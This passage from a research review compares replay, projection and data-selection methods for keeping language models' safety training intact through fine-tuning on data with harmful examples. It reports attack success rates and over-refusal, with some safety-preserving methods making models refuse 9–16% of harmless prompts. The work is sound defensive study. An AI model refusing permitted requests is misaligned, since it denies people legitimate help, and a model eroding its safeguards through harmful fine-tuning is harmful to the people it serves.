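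| Method | Math: harmless data | Math: 10% harmful | Sentiment: harmless data | Sentiment: 10% harmful | Code: harmless data | Code: 10% harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 66.0 | 76.7 | 6.2 | 78.3 | 46.4 | 86.9 |
| DER | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 1.7 |
| Refresh Learning | 0.2 | – | 0.2 | – | 0.0 | – |
| A-GEM | 0.9 | 16.6 | 1.6 | 15.0 | 0.4 | 6.8 |
| LwF | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 4.3 | 4.3 |
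| MagMax | 16.0 | – | 2.2 | – | 9.3 | – |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 44.8 | – | 1.6 | – | 8.7 | – |
| SafeInstr | – | 5.8 | – | 6.4 | – | 7.2 |
| Lisa | 0 | 1.8 | – | 6.6 | – | 1.2 |
| Safe LoRA | – | 24.4 | – | 72.4 | – | 35.5 |

DER lowered task performance only slightly. On harmless data, the math score was 22.0% with DER and 24.8% with ordinary LoRA, a difference of 14 problems out of 500. Sentiment accuracy fell by one point and the coding score by 1.8. Elastic weight consolidation cut the coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%, and Refresh Learning lowered sentiment accuracy by eight points.

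Even when the harmful share of the math dataset rose to 30%, DER kept the attack success rate at 4.8%, compared with 84.8% for ordinary LoRA. At 10% harmful data, storing 50 examples instead of 250 raised DER's rate from 2.3% to 3.5%. DER also reduced attack success on two other models fine-tuned on the math problems, from 83.7% to 7.1% on Mistral-7B and from 78.8% to 4.0% on Gemma-2B.

LwF's results look less reliable. Its attack success rates on harmless and contaminated data are identical on all three tasks, so one set may be a copy of the other. When the harmful share of the math data rose to 20%, LwF's attack success rate jumped to 55.6%.

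Alssum and colleagues measured over-refusal only for models trained on data with 10% harmful examples. Models trained with DER refused 14.4% of harmless prompts after math, 8.9% after sentiment and 16.1% after code, while those trained with ordinary LoRA refused about 1%. The paper doesn't report the rate for the safety-trained model before fine-tuning. Because DER copies that model's outputs, it may have preserved existing over-refusal instead of causing it.

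A-GEM and Safe LoRA use a form of projection, but neither protects a subspace during training. The comparison includes no method like GPM, Adam-NSCL or GuardSpace, and every test used a single round of fine-tuning.

On harmless data, A-GEM matched DER's safety and had slightly better task scores, so avoiding conflicts with safety training was enough. With 10% harmful data, it did much worse. Alssum and colleagues attribute this to the direct conflict between harmful examples and safety training. A-GEM also never moves the model back toward safety, so any damage that gets through remains. SafeGrad also removes the conflicting part of each update, but it adds the safety gradient to every step, and its harmful scores stayed low even with 25% harmful data. The models and tests differed, but this suggests that adding the safety gradient matters when the data are harmful. Null-space projection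 may still work on such data, since GuardSpace did well with 20% harmful data.

### Filtering the customer's data instead

Bach and colleagues use neither replay nor projection in their own method. They leave out the customer's examples that would change the model most. For each batch, the trainer:

1. Computes the loss on every example and drops those more than one standard deviation from the average.
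2. Computes the size of each remaining example's gradient.
3. Trains on the examples closest to the median size, keeping 20% of the original batch.

They first tested the idea on Dolly. Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 3,000 random examples had raised its attack success rate from 3.2% to 9.8%. The rate reached 15.1% when they instead chose the 3,000 examples with the largest gradients, but only 4.9% when they chose 3,000 with mid-sized gradients.

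They also included selection in the four-round test where O-LoRA did well. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over the checkpoints after each round, with the average task score in parentheses.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 36.7 (59.1) | 44.2 (46.5) | 16.6 (54.2) |
| Random selection | 31.1 (58.9) | 31.9 (46.8) | 11.8 (55.0) |
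| O-LoRA | 16.5 (55.7) | 23.3 (47.9) | 6.8 (58.8) |
| Middling gradients | 10.2 (60.9) | 18.3 (46.4) | 6.0 (58.1) |

Selection had the lowest average rate on all three models, but its lead over O-LoRA is uncertain because both methods' rates varied widely between checkpoints. Choosing the smallest gradients instead of moderate ones made the models even safer but lowered the task score by one or two points.

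The examples with the largest gradients mostly had very short answers, averaging 11.5 tokens (pieces of words), compared with 54.6 for those with mid-sized gradients. They were often classification or factual questions, where the model would normally write more. This may limit the method, because if all of a customer's examples have one-word answers, the filter can't choose examples with longer answers and smaller gradients.

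The method stores no safety examples, so, like projection, it can't repair damage. Bach and colleagues didn't compare it with replay or measure over-refusal.

### A direct comparison in the reverse direction

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared projection with replay directly in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, but they were protecting general skills during safety training. Their projection method, OGPSA, computes gradients on small samples of general data every few steps and removes those gradient directions from each safety update. The replay version mixes 10,000 general examples with 10,000 safety examples.

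On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, safety training alone raised the score on StrongReject, a test of refusing harmful requests, from 44.8% to 90.5%. The score reached 87.4% with projection but only 70.4% with replay. Instruction-following accuracy, originally 64.3%, was 63.0% with projection and 53.4% with replay. Projection clearly did better on both measures, although the large share of general data in the replay mix probably diluted the safety training. Sun and colleagues say that future work needs stronger baselines with matched computation.

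Their results also show that refreshing the directions matters. During preference training, accuracy on short factual questions was 3.35% when they refreshed the directions every five steps, 1.50% when they never did, and 1.57% without projection. A fixed set thus gave no protection on this test, even within one run, but it scored highest on a broader knowledge test.

### What each method costs

Replay needs suitable safety data in every round. A model's developer probably has it, but someone who downloads the model may not. *GR-SAP* (2026) has the model write its own safety examples before fine-tuning and reports protection comparable to replaying the original data. It also made some models with weak safety training less harmful than they were at the start, which projection isn't designed to do.

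The bigger risk of replaying safety examples is over-refusal. *DataRx* (2026) varied the share of safety data in fine-tuning on math and found that lower attack success generally came with more refusals of harmless prompts. In *Preventing Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025), adding safety examples improved safety less and less, while over-refusal kept rising. Adding harmless prompts that look harmful can help. When *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning* (2026) mixed an equal number of them into the safety training of an 8-billion-parameter model, refusals on two sets of such prompts fell from 74–84% to 30–51%, while attack success rose by three to five percentage points. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado found that distillation avoids much of the problem if the original model rarely over-refuses.

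Projection also needs safety data, though possibly only once. A small set can be enough, since Guo, Wu and Yiu report that cutting SafeAnchor's calibration set from 500 examples to 100 lowered the safety score by only 2.1 points. Adding examples has a different drawback than it does in replay, because each one can block more update directions. Niu and colleagues found that larger samples of general data protected general skills better but left less room for safety training. Refreshing the protected directions requires the stored data again.

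Neither method is clearly faster. In Sun and colleagues' test, safety training took 1 hour 49 minutes alone, 2 hours 56 minutes with projection and 4 hours 5 minutes with replay. But Ruellan and Benavides-Prado replayed only 500 examples alongside 5,000 new ones, which increased the number of training steps by about 10%. Bach and colleagues' selection method took 50% longer than ordinary fine-tuning, while O-LoRA took 3% longer.

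### The missing comparison

The closest existing comparisons over several rounds give conflicting results. In the SafeAnchor study, strict projection beat mixing in safety examples, but replaying refusals may not maintain the truthfulness and bias scores that make up most of that study's safety score. Distillation beat Safe LoRA on Llama in Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's study, but Safe LoRA is a poor proxy for null-space projection.

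A fair test would give input-side projection and distillation the same safety-trained model and the same stored examples, including harmless prompts that look harmful. The researchers would use each method to train the model on the same long sequence of datasets, including at least one general instruction dataset. They would tune the methods until the two resulting models had equal over-refusal rates on separate prompts, then compare attack success on kinds of harm missing from the stored examples, along with task scores and computing time.

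The test should also include distillation and projection together. Neither SafeGrad's tests nor SafeAnchor's show how much projection would add to a model that already has good replay.
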